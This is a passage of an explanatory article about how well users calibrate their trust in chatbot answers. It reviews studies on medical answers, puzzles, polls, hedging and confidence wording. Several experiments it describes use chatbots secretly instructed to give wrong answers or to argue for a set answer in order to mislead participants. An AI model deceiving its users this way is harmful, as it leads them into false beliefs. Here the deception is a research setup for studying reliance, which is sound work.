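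The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would get many more of these questions right. If users are still as confident as they were then, they may now be roughly calibrated on such questions, or even underconfident. It is less clear whether they would be any better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the mistakes a more accurate model still makes could be harder for a layperson to notice.

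### Judging medical answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) examined medical answers, where more is at stake than in the trivia experiment. The researchers took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each of the model's answers was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers classed an answer as low in accuracy if most of the verdicts were "maybe" or "no". By this standard, 44% of the answers were low in accuracy and 56% were high.

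In one study, researchers showed 96 people a random selection of answers by doctors and by a language model, without saying who had written which. The participants had to imagine that they were the patient.

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

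People called 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid and were about as willing to follow them as a doctor's. Willingness to follow did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer. If "valid" counts as a high rating and "not valid" as a low one, the AUROC between the two kinds of AI answer is 0.54. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because a yes-or-no rating loses the finer differences that a percentage would show. Both kinds of AI answer were about 40 words long, and Shekar and colleagues found no significant difference in tone or reading difficulty, so participants would have needed some medical knowledge to tell them apart.

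The title's claim that people "over trust" these answers is harder to establish. An answer could be classed as low-accuracy without being false, since three "maybes" and a "yes" were enough. The physicians who sorted the answers also seem to have known that a model wrote them. In a follow-up, physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers lower than the doctors' for accuracy, while a different group who didn't know rated the two about equally. Some answers may have been classed as low-accuracy partly because of prejudice against AI.

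The participants didn't know that a model had written any of the answers, so their ratings show how believable they found the text, not their alethic trust in the model. A separate experiment with 100 people comes closer to measuring that trust, because it labelled the answers as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI help, regardless of their real source. The labels generally made little difference. People trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when they were labelled "Doctor", but the label didn't significantly increase trust in low-accuracy ones. So people don't seem to have trusted inaccurate answers only because they thought a doctor had written them.

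### Following a chatbot that is wrong half the time

Laypeople can't check most medical advice by thinking about it, but they can check the answer to a puzzle. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. When asked for the price of the ball, many people say ten cents, but the correct answer is five.

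In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, built into the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to about half the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short, confident explanation. People with access to the chatbot used it a little over half the time. When they did, they adopted its answer in 92.7% of cases where it was right and 79.8% where it was wrong.

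Participants working alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. With access to the chatbot, participants answered 71.0% correctly when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach unaided, and more than half of the answers from people working alone were wrong. Someone who has already thought "ten cents" gives up little by accepting the same answer from a chatbot. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, though it understates the effect on people who opened the chat because it also includes those who didn't.

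Participants also had good reason to expect correct answers. GPT-4o's ordinary accuracy on famous puzzles was surely much better than 50%, and nobody had told them that the researchers had tampered with the chatbot. A person who solves fewer than half of these puzzles alone and thinks the chatbot gets 90% right should usually accept its answers. Shaw and Nave do show, however, that people seldom noticed the mistakes, even when a minute's arithmetic would have exposed them. Treating "adopted" as a high rating and "rejected" as a low one gives an AUROC of 0.56.

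Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their own answers from 65.3% to 77.0%. People with the chatbot got about 51% of answers correct, whether its advice was right or wrong, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. The chatbot therefore increased overconfidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy, from about 20 percentage points to about 26.

A third experiment, with 450 people online, tested whether money and feedback would make people more careful. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had got it right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers, 92.2% against 87.6%, so they weren't simply more suspicious of every answer. Calculated as before,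 their AUROC was 0.67, and the other group's was 0.54. Shaw and Nave introduced the payments and feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The careful group still got only 45.5% of questions right when the chatbot misled them, compared with 64.2% on a question they answered without a chatbot. Across all the questions with a chatbot, they scored 63.3%, so a chatbot that was wrong half the time gave them no benefit.

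Participants in this experiment also reported their confidence after every question. They answered 74.4% of questions correctly when the chatbot was right and only 37.7% when it was wrong, but they were about equally confident in both cases. Still, the answers they felt surer of were more often correct.

### Low trust in surveys

People express much less trust when asked about AI in general. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 American adults in March 2026. Only 21% thought they could trust information generated by AI most or almost all of the time, while 49% said "only some of the time" and 27% said "hardly ever". Yet 51% had used AI to research a topic they were curious about, and 20% had used it for medical advice. The share who had used it for research was up from 37% a year earlier, but trust had barely changed from the 22% reported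 in Quinnipiac University Poll (2025).

News shows a similar pattern. The Reuters Institute's *Digital news report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Press Gazette reports that a fifth of them trusted answers from AI chatbots, while 37% trusted the news in general. Trust was higher among people who use the chatbots. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, 44% of active users trusted AI-generated news. Only 4% regularly clicked through to the original sources.

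At least 30% of American adults must have used AI for research without saying that they trust it most of the time (51% minus 21%). This difference between use and trust needn't be a contradiction, though Chetan Jaiswal, a professor at Quinnipiac, called it a striking one. People can use a tool for research without believing what it tells them. For example, someone might ask a chatbot for the names of three books on the Hundred Years' War and then look for them in a library catalogue, losing only a minute if one of them doesn't exist.

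This explains only part of the use. Someone who relies on an answer without fully believing it would normally check it when the stakes are high, but the figure for clicking through to sources suggests that checking is uncommon, at least for news. Checking may also seem hard. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), an American poll from July and August, only 20% said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

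People can also believe that a source is accurate and still not want to rely on it alone. A Quinnipiac University poll asked respondents to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would have relied solely on the AI, and 81% wanted both the AI and a human. O'Neill, a Quinnipiac professor, took this as a sign of low trust, but it could equally reflect good sense, because two readers who make different mistakes may together catch more than the better one would alone.

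The wording of the trust question also matters. Quinnipiac asked how much of the time people "can trust" information generated by AI. Some respondents might take this to mean how often the information is true, and others how often they could safely leave it unchecked. Two people who both believe that 80% of a chatbot's statements are true could therefore answer "most of the time" and "hardly ever", the second because she doesn't know which 20% are false. Researchers can't convert such answers into probabilities. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, participants had to give a number for how likely a particular answer was to be correct.

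People may also think of different things when they answer the two kinds of question. "Information generated by AI" includes fake videos and invented news stories, and 28% of Quinnipiac's respondents said they had shared a video and later found out that AI had made it. Someone could distrust such information in general and still consistently give a probability of 0.95 to a chatbot's answer about the boiling point of ethanol. The respondents differ too, since 27% of Quinnipiac's volunteered that they had never used AI tools.

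A user's general and particular estimates can differ only so far before they become inconsistent. Suppose a user says that her chatbot is right 70% of the time on the sort of question she asks it, and then gives each of its next 100 answers a 0.9 probability of being true. Her individual probabilities imply about 90 true answers, but her general estimate implies about 70. Unless those 100 questions are unusually easy, she would have to revise one of the estimates to be consistent. A person could plausibly hold both, because a general question reminds her of errors she has heard about, while a particular answer comes with an explanation that makes it sound right. The surveys and the experiments had different participants, so they can't show how common this inconsistency is. An experimenter could find out by asking the same users for both estimates.

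### Overconfident on one subject and underconfident on another

Whether a user is overconfident depends on what she asks about. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on trivia, for example, was 85% on one selection of questions and 63% on another. Auditors writing in the medical journal *BMJ Open* rated 49.6% of chatbots' answers to health questions as problematic, but the percentage might have been far lower or higher if they had chosen other questions. It also doesn't measure how many answers were false, because an answer can be problematic without being false.

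A user who gives every chatbot answer a probability of 0.75 would be underconfident in GPT-4o mini by 10 points on the broad sample of trivia and overconfident by 12 on the harder selection. She would be underconfident by about 15 points in the best model in the study of Colombian law, which answered 90.5% of the questions correctly. On the auditors' health questions, she would be overconfident by about 25 points if she counts "not problematic" answers as true. Her probabilities could look well calibrated when averaged over all these cases, even though they are wrong in each case.

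A headline about an audit can therefore also make a user trust a chatbot too little. If the man on warfarin read that half of chatbots' health answers were problematic and lowered his probability that the warning was true to 0.5, he would probably be underconfident, because his question is likely easy for a chatbot.

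## What users infer from earlier answers and from their own knowledge

People who ask a chatbot a question have usually seen it answer others, so many of them already have an estimate of its accuracy before they read the new answer. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes this inference with a "human generalization function", which takes a question and a model's answer to it and returns the probability that a person then assigns to the model getting a second question right. Someone who has watched a model solve college physics problems may expect it to do elementary arithmetic correctly but draw no conclusion about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

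Vafa and colleagues measured how seeing a language model answer one question changes people's expectations about another. They asked people online how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them its answer to a different question and let them revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. When they did, their revisions were similar. BERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on the responses, predicted whether people would revise with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a predictor that knew only whether the first answer was right.

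People revised their expectations of the model more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. Over 10,000 random pairs, the average chance of a revision, as estimated with BERT, was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. This is often rational under Bayes' theorem, because a wrong answer is more surprising to someone who already expects the model to be right.

Generalising from a model's earlier answers fails when the model can do one task but not another that people also expect it to do. Llama-2, a model from 2023, worked out an economic quantity from figures for income and spending but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It kept track of football players swapping positions in one puzzle but lost track in an almost identical one. In each case, seeing the correct answer had made people more confident that the model would get the other question right.

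Vafa and colleagues also claim that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences. They scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. GPT-4 came first, with 0.569, when they weighted misplaced confidence and misplaced doubt equally. It came last, with 0.379, when they weighted misplaced confidence as heavily as a user would who relies on an answer only if she is 99% sure of it. Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first on that measure, but with only 0.392. With that weighting, the score is almost entirely the average doubt people have about wrong answers. For both models, people would have given a wrong answer a little over a 0.6 probability of being right. The small difference between the models rests on 500 pairs of questions and on beliefs that BERT predicted. The score also adjusts for the number of mistakes, so GPT-4 gets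 no credit for making fewer. A safer conclusion is that people found it no easier to foresee which questions the better models would get wrong.

### What people find hard

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) proposes that many of these inferences come from "human projection", in which people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for an AI too. It combines the assumptions that difficulty is the same for both and that a single underlying ability determines performance on every task in a field.

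These assumptions work well for students. Suppose a strong student solves 99% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 90% and 10%. The weak student is ten times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy problem, but only 1.8 times as likely to fail a hard one, so a teacher who doesn't know which student she has learns more from a failure on an easy problem. She learns more from a success on a hard problem than on an easy one, because the strong student is five times as likely as the weak one to solve a hard problem, but only 1.1 times as likely to solve an easy one.

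Dreyfuss and Raux tested the rule on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They defined a problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. In August 2023, ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the adults. It got about a fifth of the problems wrong, whether people found them easy or hard.

The researchers then paid 911 people for accurate estimates of whether ChatGPT had solved particular problems. The average estimate was 80%, almost exactly right. But people expected too much of ChatGPT on the easiest problems, where the average estimate was about 90%, and too little on the hardest, where it was about 65%. Answering 82% every time would have been more accurate. Estimates fell with difficulty about half as steeply as when another 222 people made estimates about a randomly chosen person. This suggests that people only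 partly assume that what is hard for humans is hard for an AI, or that they simply think machines are better at mathematics.

People also updated as the rule predicts. A success raised their estimate more if the problem was hard for humans, and a failure lowered it more if the problem was easy. The second effect was fairly small. If 70% more of the adults got a problem wrong, a failure on it lowered the estimate by about five points less. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) found something similar with images. When an AI failed to highlight a barely visible person near a railway track, people cut its rating by about 30 points. They cut it by about 12 more if a human would easily have seen the person, so most of the penalty was for the miss itself.

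In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether experience corrects this mistake. People made 60 choices between a human and an AI, and after each one learned whether their pick had solved the problem. Humans did better on the easy problems (78% against 66%), and the AI did much better on the hard ones (66% against 23%), so the best choice was the human for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. When the AI had a name and a human manner, 34% of people ended up choosing it for both kinds of problem, and 55% made the best choice. When it was presented as a "black box", 15% chose it for both and 73% made the best choice. Each group had fewer than 60 people, but the result fits the idea that people who think of an AI as a person expect it to fail where a person would.

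A field experiment used real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. Dreyfuss and Raux explain the design with a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where to install the seat and an answer about baby food are both useless to her, but no sensible person would give the one about baby food. About 900 parents saw mistakes of one type or the other, which other parents had rated as equally useless. The stranger mistakes lowered parents' belief in Dewey's performance by 80% more than the more sensible ones did. Of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% then asked for a link to Dewey, compared with 49% of those who saw the more sensible ones.

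Dreyfuss and Raux think the parents overreacted to Dewey's strange mistakes, because most of its answers are good. But the parents saw only bad answers. Showing that they were wrong to treat strange mistakes as a worse sign than ordinary ones would require evidence that chatbots that make strange mistakes are at least as accurate as chatbots that make ordinary ones.

Projection misleads users only where a model's successes and failures differ from a person's, and users usually can't tell in advance where that is. The models that Michael and colleagues tested did much worse on law school logic puzzles than on easy science questions, as a person would. ChatGPT 3.5 is also an old model, and a current one would probably solve nearly all the school problems.

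### After a run of confident mistakes

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, tracked people's trust over 60 consecutive answers. A simulated AI answered invented questions, so nobody could look up the truth. It displayed a confidence figure with each answer. Participants judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgment and then learned the truth. In the control group, 70% of the answers were right, and the AI generally showed higher confidence in those. Another group saw ten such answers, then five wrong ones with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more like the first ten.

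The control group bet 7 cents on average and the other group 5. In a follow-up, a single confident mistake had no clear effect, but five had a lasting effect. People who had seen five confident mistakes bet an average of 5.4 cents up to the 40th answer and 5.3 cents after it. In that later period, they judged which answers were right almost as well as people who had seen no such mistakes (90% against 92%), so they had relearned how to read the confidence figure but were still reluctant to bet on it. Five correct answers with low confidence did less damage.

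Bets measure alethic trust imperfectly, because a participant should have bet ten cents whether she was certain that an answer was right or certain that it was wrong. A low bet therefore shows only that she was unsure. Some lasting caution was also reasonable for participants who saw the confident mistakes. Counting every answer equally, they would have seen about 7 of the first 15 come out right, and 38 or 39 of all 60, which is 64% rather than 70%. They also could not know that the bad run was over. Their caution still cost them money, since they earned about 4.0 cents per answer afterwards, compared with 5.2 in the control group.

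Mistrust also spread from one subject to another. When the confident mistakes were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. Vafa and colleagues found that one answer rarely changes people's expectations about an unrelated question, but five confident mistakes within a few minutes are stronger evidence than one answer. They are also partly evidence about the confidence figure. If the figure is meaningless in mathematics, users have reason to doubt it in trivia too, even if the system answers trivia questions correctly.

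In everyday use, people encounter mistakes days or weeks apart. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, about their everyday use of language models. All but five had used one, and about two-thirds of those users said they had encountered hallucinations. When asked how hallucinations affected their trust, 49% reported no effect, 20% a slight loss and 31% a significant loss. These figures don't isolate the effect of past mistakes, because some people lost trust only when they saw the survey's example of a hallucination, and others had been sceptical from the start and had less trust to lose.

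Ryser and colleagues conclude that users adjust their trust to the context instead of withdrawing it. In their survey, 38% said they always checked a model's answers, 51% said they checked in some situations and 11% said they never did. One participant was more likely to check an answer if a mistake would matter, if they knew little about the subject or if the answer seemed illogical. Another trusted the chatbot 100% when a wrong answer was acceptable, and 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. This second participant's percentages describe reliance rather than alethic trust, unless the important questions were also the harder ones.

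The survey can't show that anyone's trust was at the right level, because it didn't record how often the answers were true. The figures on checking are also doubtful, because some people who said they always checked also admitted to accepting the model's summaries uncritically.

### Users who can check and users who cannot

A model's mistake can lower a user's estimate of its reliability only if she finds out about it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 123 students answer two-option questions on science, logic and probability. The students then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", which was GPT-4.5 instructed to argue for a particular answer. It argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four discussions, and the students learned the correct answer after each one.

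In the fifth discussion, the adviser always disagreed with the student on a question she was unsure about. Students adopted its answer 95% of the time if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The last figure is remarkable because there were only two options, so a student who had learned that her adviser was always wrong could have kept her own answer.

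The students noticed the mistakes, but they could not tell from the adviser's record whether it lacked competence or sincerity. On a seven-point scale, those whose adviser was always wrong rated the explanation that it had made errors 5.7 and the explanation that someone had instructed it to mislead them 5.9. The cause matters to a user who wants to know whether the same model would be more accurate under a different operator.

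Across the experiments, people learned to favor a helpful adviser over an unhelpful one only when they were told the correct answers. With this feedback, they came to follow the helpful adviser 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without it, they followed the helpful one 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%.

The study's design helps explain why people without feedback did so badly. For the first four discussions, Jones and colleagues chose two questions that the student had confidently got right and two that she had confidently got wrong. An adviser that was always right therefore agreed with her twice and disagreed twice, as did one that was always wrong. If she judged them by how well they fitted her existing beliefs, she would have found them equally good.

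In ordinary use, fit with one's own beliefs is worth more than that, but how much more depends on what one knows. Suppose each question has two options, the user would be right with probability u, the model is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. They then agree with probability

ua + (1 − u)(1 − a)

| User's own accuracy | Agreement with a model that is 90% accurate | Agreement with a model that is 60% accurate |
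|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 58% | 52% |
| 90% | 82% | 58% |

A user who is guessing learns nothing about a model's accuracy from how often it agrees with her. A user who is right 60% of the time would need hundreds of questions to tell the two models apart, while an expert would need only a couple of dozen, even without looking anything up.

Checking a model's answers against one's own knowledge is unreliable for users who misjudge how much they know. Someone who is right half the time but thinks he is right 90% of the time will agree with a perfect model on half the questions and conclude that it is guessing. This method also makes a model seem more accurate than it is when it makes the same mistakes as its user, as Shaw and Nave's chatbot often did.

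Jones and colleagues found some evidence that firm beliefs help people tell true advice from false. Advisers were more persuasive when they argued for the truth than for a falsehood, but only with people who were already very confident of their own answer.

Experts don't always check everything they could. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes ten experts who judged a system's answers about scholarly papers. They devised careful tests, such as whether a piece of information came from a paper's text or its figures, but only one set out to check whether the citations were correct. The others found wrong citations by accident. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices who used chatbots for a machine-learning task, cites earlier research in which beginners struggled with more basic steps, such as asking good questions, picking out the relevant results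 and verifying them. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing them can't show how much expertise improves a user's estimates.

### Eighteen out of twenty

Suppose the man on warfarin is an electrician. He has asked the chatbot 20 questions about wiring and checked the answers, and 18 were correct. He now asks which herbal remedies are safe to take with warfarin, a subject he knows nothing about, and he gives each answer a 90% chance of being correct. If the chatbot's accuracy on this subject is only 60%, he is overconfident by 30 percentage points. If it tells him that ten remedies are safe, he will expect one of them to be unsafe, but on average four will be.

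His 90% figure is uncertain even for wiring, because a chatbot with an accuracy anywhere from about 70% to 97% could quite easily get 18 out of 20 questions right. Asking more questions about wiring would reduce only this uncertainty. After 180 correct answers out of 200, he could be fairly sure that the chatbot is about 90% accurate on wiring and still be just as wrong about its accuracy on herbs.

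The results of Vafa and colleagues suggest that a single answer about wiring would not change his expectations about herbs. But he has to start from some estimate, and *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that people expect an AI to be good at most things. In the study, 203 people answered trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and estimated how another person or an AI had done on the same questions. Those who received no feedback expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3 questions out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less between subjects than a person's. Someone with these expectations will treat 18 out of 20 in one subject as the chatbot's score in general.

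In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) explains why a general score can mislead. In his economic model, an AI is reliable near the points it knows and less reliable in the gaps between them, and users can't see where the gaps are. He compares this to a bridge whose supports are alternately two and eight metres apart. The average gap is five metres, but 80% of the crossing is over the long gaps, so the gap beneath a person crossing is 6.8 metres on average. Doubling the number of supports would halve every gap, but 80% of the crossing would still be over the longer ones. A test that counts every gap equally therefore makes an AI look more reliable than its users will find it, a problem that sampling users' actual questions would avoid. Gans also shows that users are slow to learn where the gaps are when questions differ in many ways or when reliability changes sharply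 between similar questions.

The electrician can't check the herbal answers himself, but he can ask a pharmacist about five of them. Those five checks can tell him more about the chatbot's accuracy on herbs than 200 checks on another subject. A chatbot with 60% accuracy has a 66% chance of getting at least two of the five wrong, while one with 90% accuracy has an 8% chance. If he thought the two rates equally likely beforehand and the pharmacist finds at least two mistakes, he should then put the probability of the lower rate at about 0.89.

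The same inference can make a user trust a chatbot too little. For example, a scholar of a little-known medieval dialect might find that only 12 of a chatbot's 20 answers about the dialect are correct, and then expect the same 60% accuracy on questions about well-documented drug interactions.

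## How wording, length and expressed confidence change the estimate

A user who believes her chatbot is right nine times in ten still has to judge whether a particular answer is correct. Often her only other clue is the answer's wording.

When a person makes a claim, its wording is a fairly good clue to whether it is true, because writing fluently and in detail usually takes knowledge. Someone who knew nothing about blood thinners would struggle to write three smooth paragraphs on what ibuprofen does to a patient on warfarin. Hedges are informative too, since most people would rather say "I think" than look foolish later. A language model, as Magnus pointed out, can write like an expert whether or not the content is right, and it has no reputation among friends to protect.

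Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, warns against treating plausible language as a stand-in for truth in a 2026 Scientific American essay, *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*. He and his colleagues call this mistake "epistemia," and he thinks readers make it because they are used to trusting fluency. He imagines a doctor who has never encountered a body but has learned from millions of patient reports how a diagnosis usually sounds. Patients might find her explanations comforting until they discovered where her knowledge came from.

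In one of their experiments, 50 people and six language models rated the credibility of news sources and gave their reasons. The models' ratings were often similar to the people's, but the models' reasons followed patterns of language, whereas people drew on facts and past events. This is evidence about how models judge, so it doesn't show how often readers mistake fluency for truth. Marks and Tegmark's experiments give some reason to doubt Quattrociocchi's further claim that a model can't represent truth at all. Even if he is right, his imaginary doctor would be worth believing if her diagnoses were usually correct, just as a thermometer is if its readings are usually correct.

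A model's wording helps users judge whether an answer is true only if the model words its true answers differently from its false ones. Suppose 80 of a chatbot's 100 answers are true, all 100 are equally fluent, and the chatbot hedges 6 of the 20 false answers and 8 of the 80 true ones. Then 8 of the 14 hedged answers are true (57%), compared with 72 of the 86 unhedged ones (84%), so a reader who notices the hedges can tell true answers from false ones a little better than a reader who notices only the fluency. If the chatbot placed the same 14 hedges at random, they would tend to make the reader doubt true and false answers at the same rate.

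If a reader judges 100 of a model's answers and responds to its fluency as she would to a person's, she raises her estimate that each answer is true. This may improve her calibration but not her ability to tell true answers from false ones.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose that a chatbot's wording should reflect its internal confidence, claim by claim. They measure internal confidence by asking the model the same question k times and counting how many of the new answers contradict the original claim, A:

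conf(A) = 1 − (answers that contradict A) / k

"1961" and "August 4, 1961" count as agreeing, because they don't contradict each other. The decisiveness of a claim, dec(A), is the probability a reader would give it going only by the language of the response. Faithfulness is the match between the two, averaged over all the claims in the response:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |dec(A) − conf(A)|

Suppose the man on warfarin asks about an obscure herbal remedy and the chatbot replies flatly that it is safe. When researchers ask again ten times, six answers agree with the first and four contradict it, so the chatbot's internal confidence is 0.6. A reader going by the wording alone might give the claim a 0.95 probability of being true. The gap is 0.35, so the faithfulness is 0.65. If the chatbot had said "probably safe, but I'm not sure", and a reader took that to mean 0.6, the faithfulness would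 be 1.

Averaging can hide a large gap. If the flat reply also includes the claim that the remedy comes in capsules, and all ten answers agree on that, this second claim has a gap of only 0.05. The response as a whole scores 0.80, although the chatbot is just as misleading as before about what the man asked.

Decisiveness resembles alethic trust based only on wording. A real user also considers her experience of the chatbot and how hard the question seems. Yona and colleagues measure decisiveness without human readers, by having a language model estimate how a reader would take the words. This costs little, but the score depends on whether the model interprets "probably" as people do. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a dataset that could help to check this. A model worded the same answer at five levels, from high confidence to complete uncertainty,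 and people then annotated the sentences.

A faithful answer can also be false. If all ten answers repeat a common mistake, a confidently worded answer gets a perfect faithfulness score. Yona and colleagues accept this and call such errors "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can fix. A hedge therefore helps users only if its wording matches the model's internal confidence and that confidence is higher for true answers than for false ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič's results on repeated errors are a reason to worry about the second condition.

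To compare models, Yona and colleagues average faithfulness evenly across levels of internal confidence, so that a model can't score well just by sounding sure about easy questions. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. A model that always sounds certain would score 0.5, which Yona and colleagues treat as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. But a model that made every claim sound 50% likely would score 0.75, because the average gap between its expressed and internal confidence would be only 0.25, and its wording would be just as useless to a reader. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 could therefore come from wording that tracks confidence better or from a more modest tone throughout.

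A model that stays silent when it is unsure can end up withholding many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and whose internal confidence has an AUROC of 0.71, towards the lower end of the 0.70 to 0.85 they found in published studies. To reduce its errors to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, it would have to withhold about 28%. They would prefer the model to give its doubtful answers with a hedge, and they would not count hedged answers that turn out wrong as hallucinations.

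The new label doesn't change whether an answer is true. A model whose hedges faithfully reflected its confidence would still hedge many true answers and state many false ones firmly, because that signal is weak, with an AUROC of 0.71. But users in Steyvers and colleagues' first experiment reached only about 0.6, so wording that conveyed even this much would be an improvement.

Yona and colleagues also worry that a model could learn to imitate the style of doubt, for example by hedging whenever a question mentions somebody obscure, without the hedges reflecting its actual uncertainty. Such hedges would be unfaithful, but this matters less to the user. If the model is in fact wrong more often about obscure people, they would still help her decide which answers to check.

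### Assertive wording with little certainty behind it

In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model sounds more assertive when it is more certain. GPT-4 judged whether political statements were true and explained its verdicts. The researchers scored each explanation's assertiveness with a version of GPT-4o they had trained on human ratings. The correlation between assertiveness and certainty was 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

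Next, 467 people in the United States rated how assertive the explanations were, from 0 ("not at all assertive") to 10. The correlation between these ratings and the model's certainty was only 0.145. This is partly due to the design. GPT-4o had rewritten each explanation to make one version more assertive and another less so, but the model's certainty was the same for all three, which was bound to weaken the correlation. For the original explanations alone, the correlation was 0.194, still low and not statistically significant.

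Ghafouri and colleagues measured what they call internal certainty by asking the model for a score along with its explanation, then rescaling the scores to fit known outcomes. Yona and colleagues would have sampled repeated answers instead. The score is also not quite internal, because the model states it. Strictly, then, the study found that the confidence a model states as a number barely agrees with the confidence its tone conveys, so a user who sees only the tone is missing information even if the score isn't internal.

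The trained model's assertiveness scores had a correlation of 0.593 with those of the survey's respondents across all the explanations, but only 0.048 within the least assertive versions. This suggests that the model can stand in for human readers in telling assertive explanations from unassertive ones, but not in ranking the least assertive. The respondents didn't say whether they believed the explanations, and a reader can notice that an explanation is assertive and believe it less for that reason.

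### What readers do with a hedge

*Relying on the Unreliable* comes closer to measuring belief. In experiments with trivia questions, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) recorded how often people relied on an answer that opened with a particular phrase.

| Opening of the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
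| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

Small differences between phrases probably mean little, since "I am sure it's" scored 84%, four points below "I'm sure it's". The large differences show that a few words at the start of an answer can raise the share of people who rely on it from almost none to almost all. This is useful if the model keeps "I am certain" for answers that are nearly always true. Otherwise, readers are reasonably relying on wording that doesn't indicate how likely the answer is to be true.

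Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, deliberately made hedging unrelated to accuracy. They had 404 people answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. One group had no AI. The other three also saw responses from a fictional "AI system A", lightly adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI's answer was right for four and wrong for four. One of the three groups saw the responses without added hedges. For the other two, half of the responses, picked at random, opened with a hedge, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

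| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |

The first-person group's four differences from the group without hedges were all significant, but none of the impersonal group's were.

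Because the AI was right half the time, we can estimate from the first two rows how often people accepted its right and wrong answers. The results are approximate because the percentages in those rows are themselves estimates from a statistical model. Without hedges, people accepted about 95% of the right answers and 67% of the wrong ones. With first-person hedges, they accepted about 98% and 52%, so the hedges mainly reduced acceptance of wrong answers. The AUROC, calculated as for Shaw and Nave's participants, rose from 0.64 to 0.73.

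The hedges were placed at random, so they gave no information about which answers were wrong. They probably helped people tell right answers from wrong ones by prompting them to check. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the internet for about 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones, and a search tends to show whether an answer is right. For users who cannot check, hedges placed this way would probably only lower confidence in the hedged answers, whether those answers were right or wrong.

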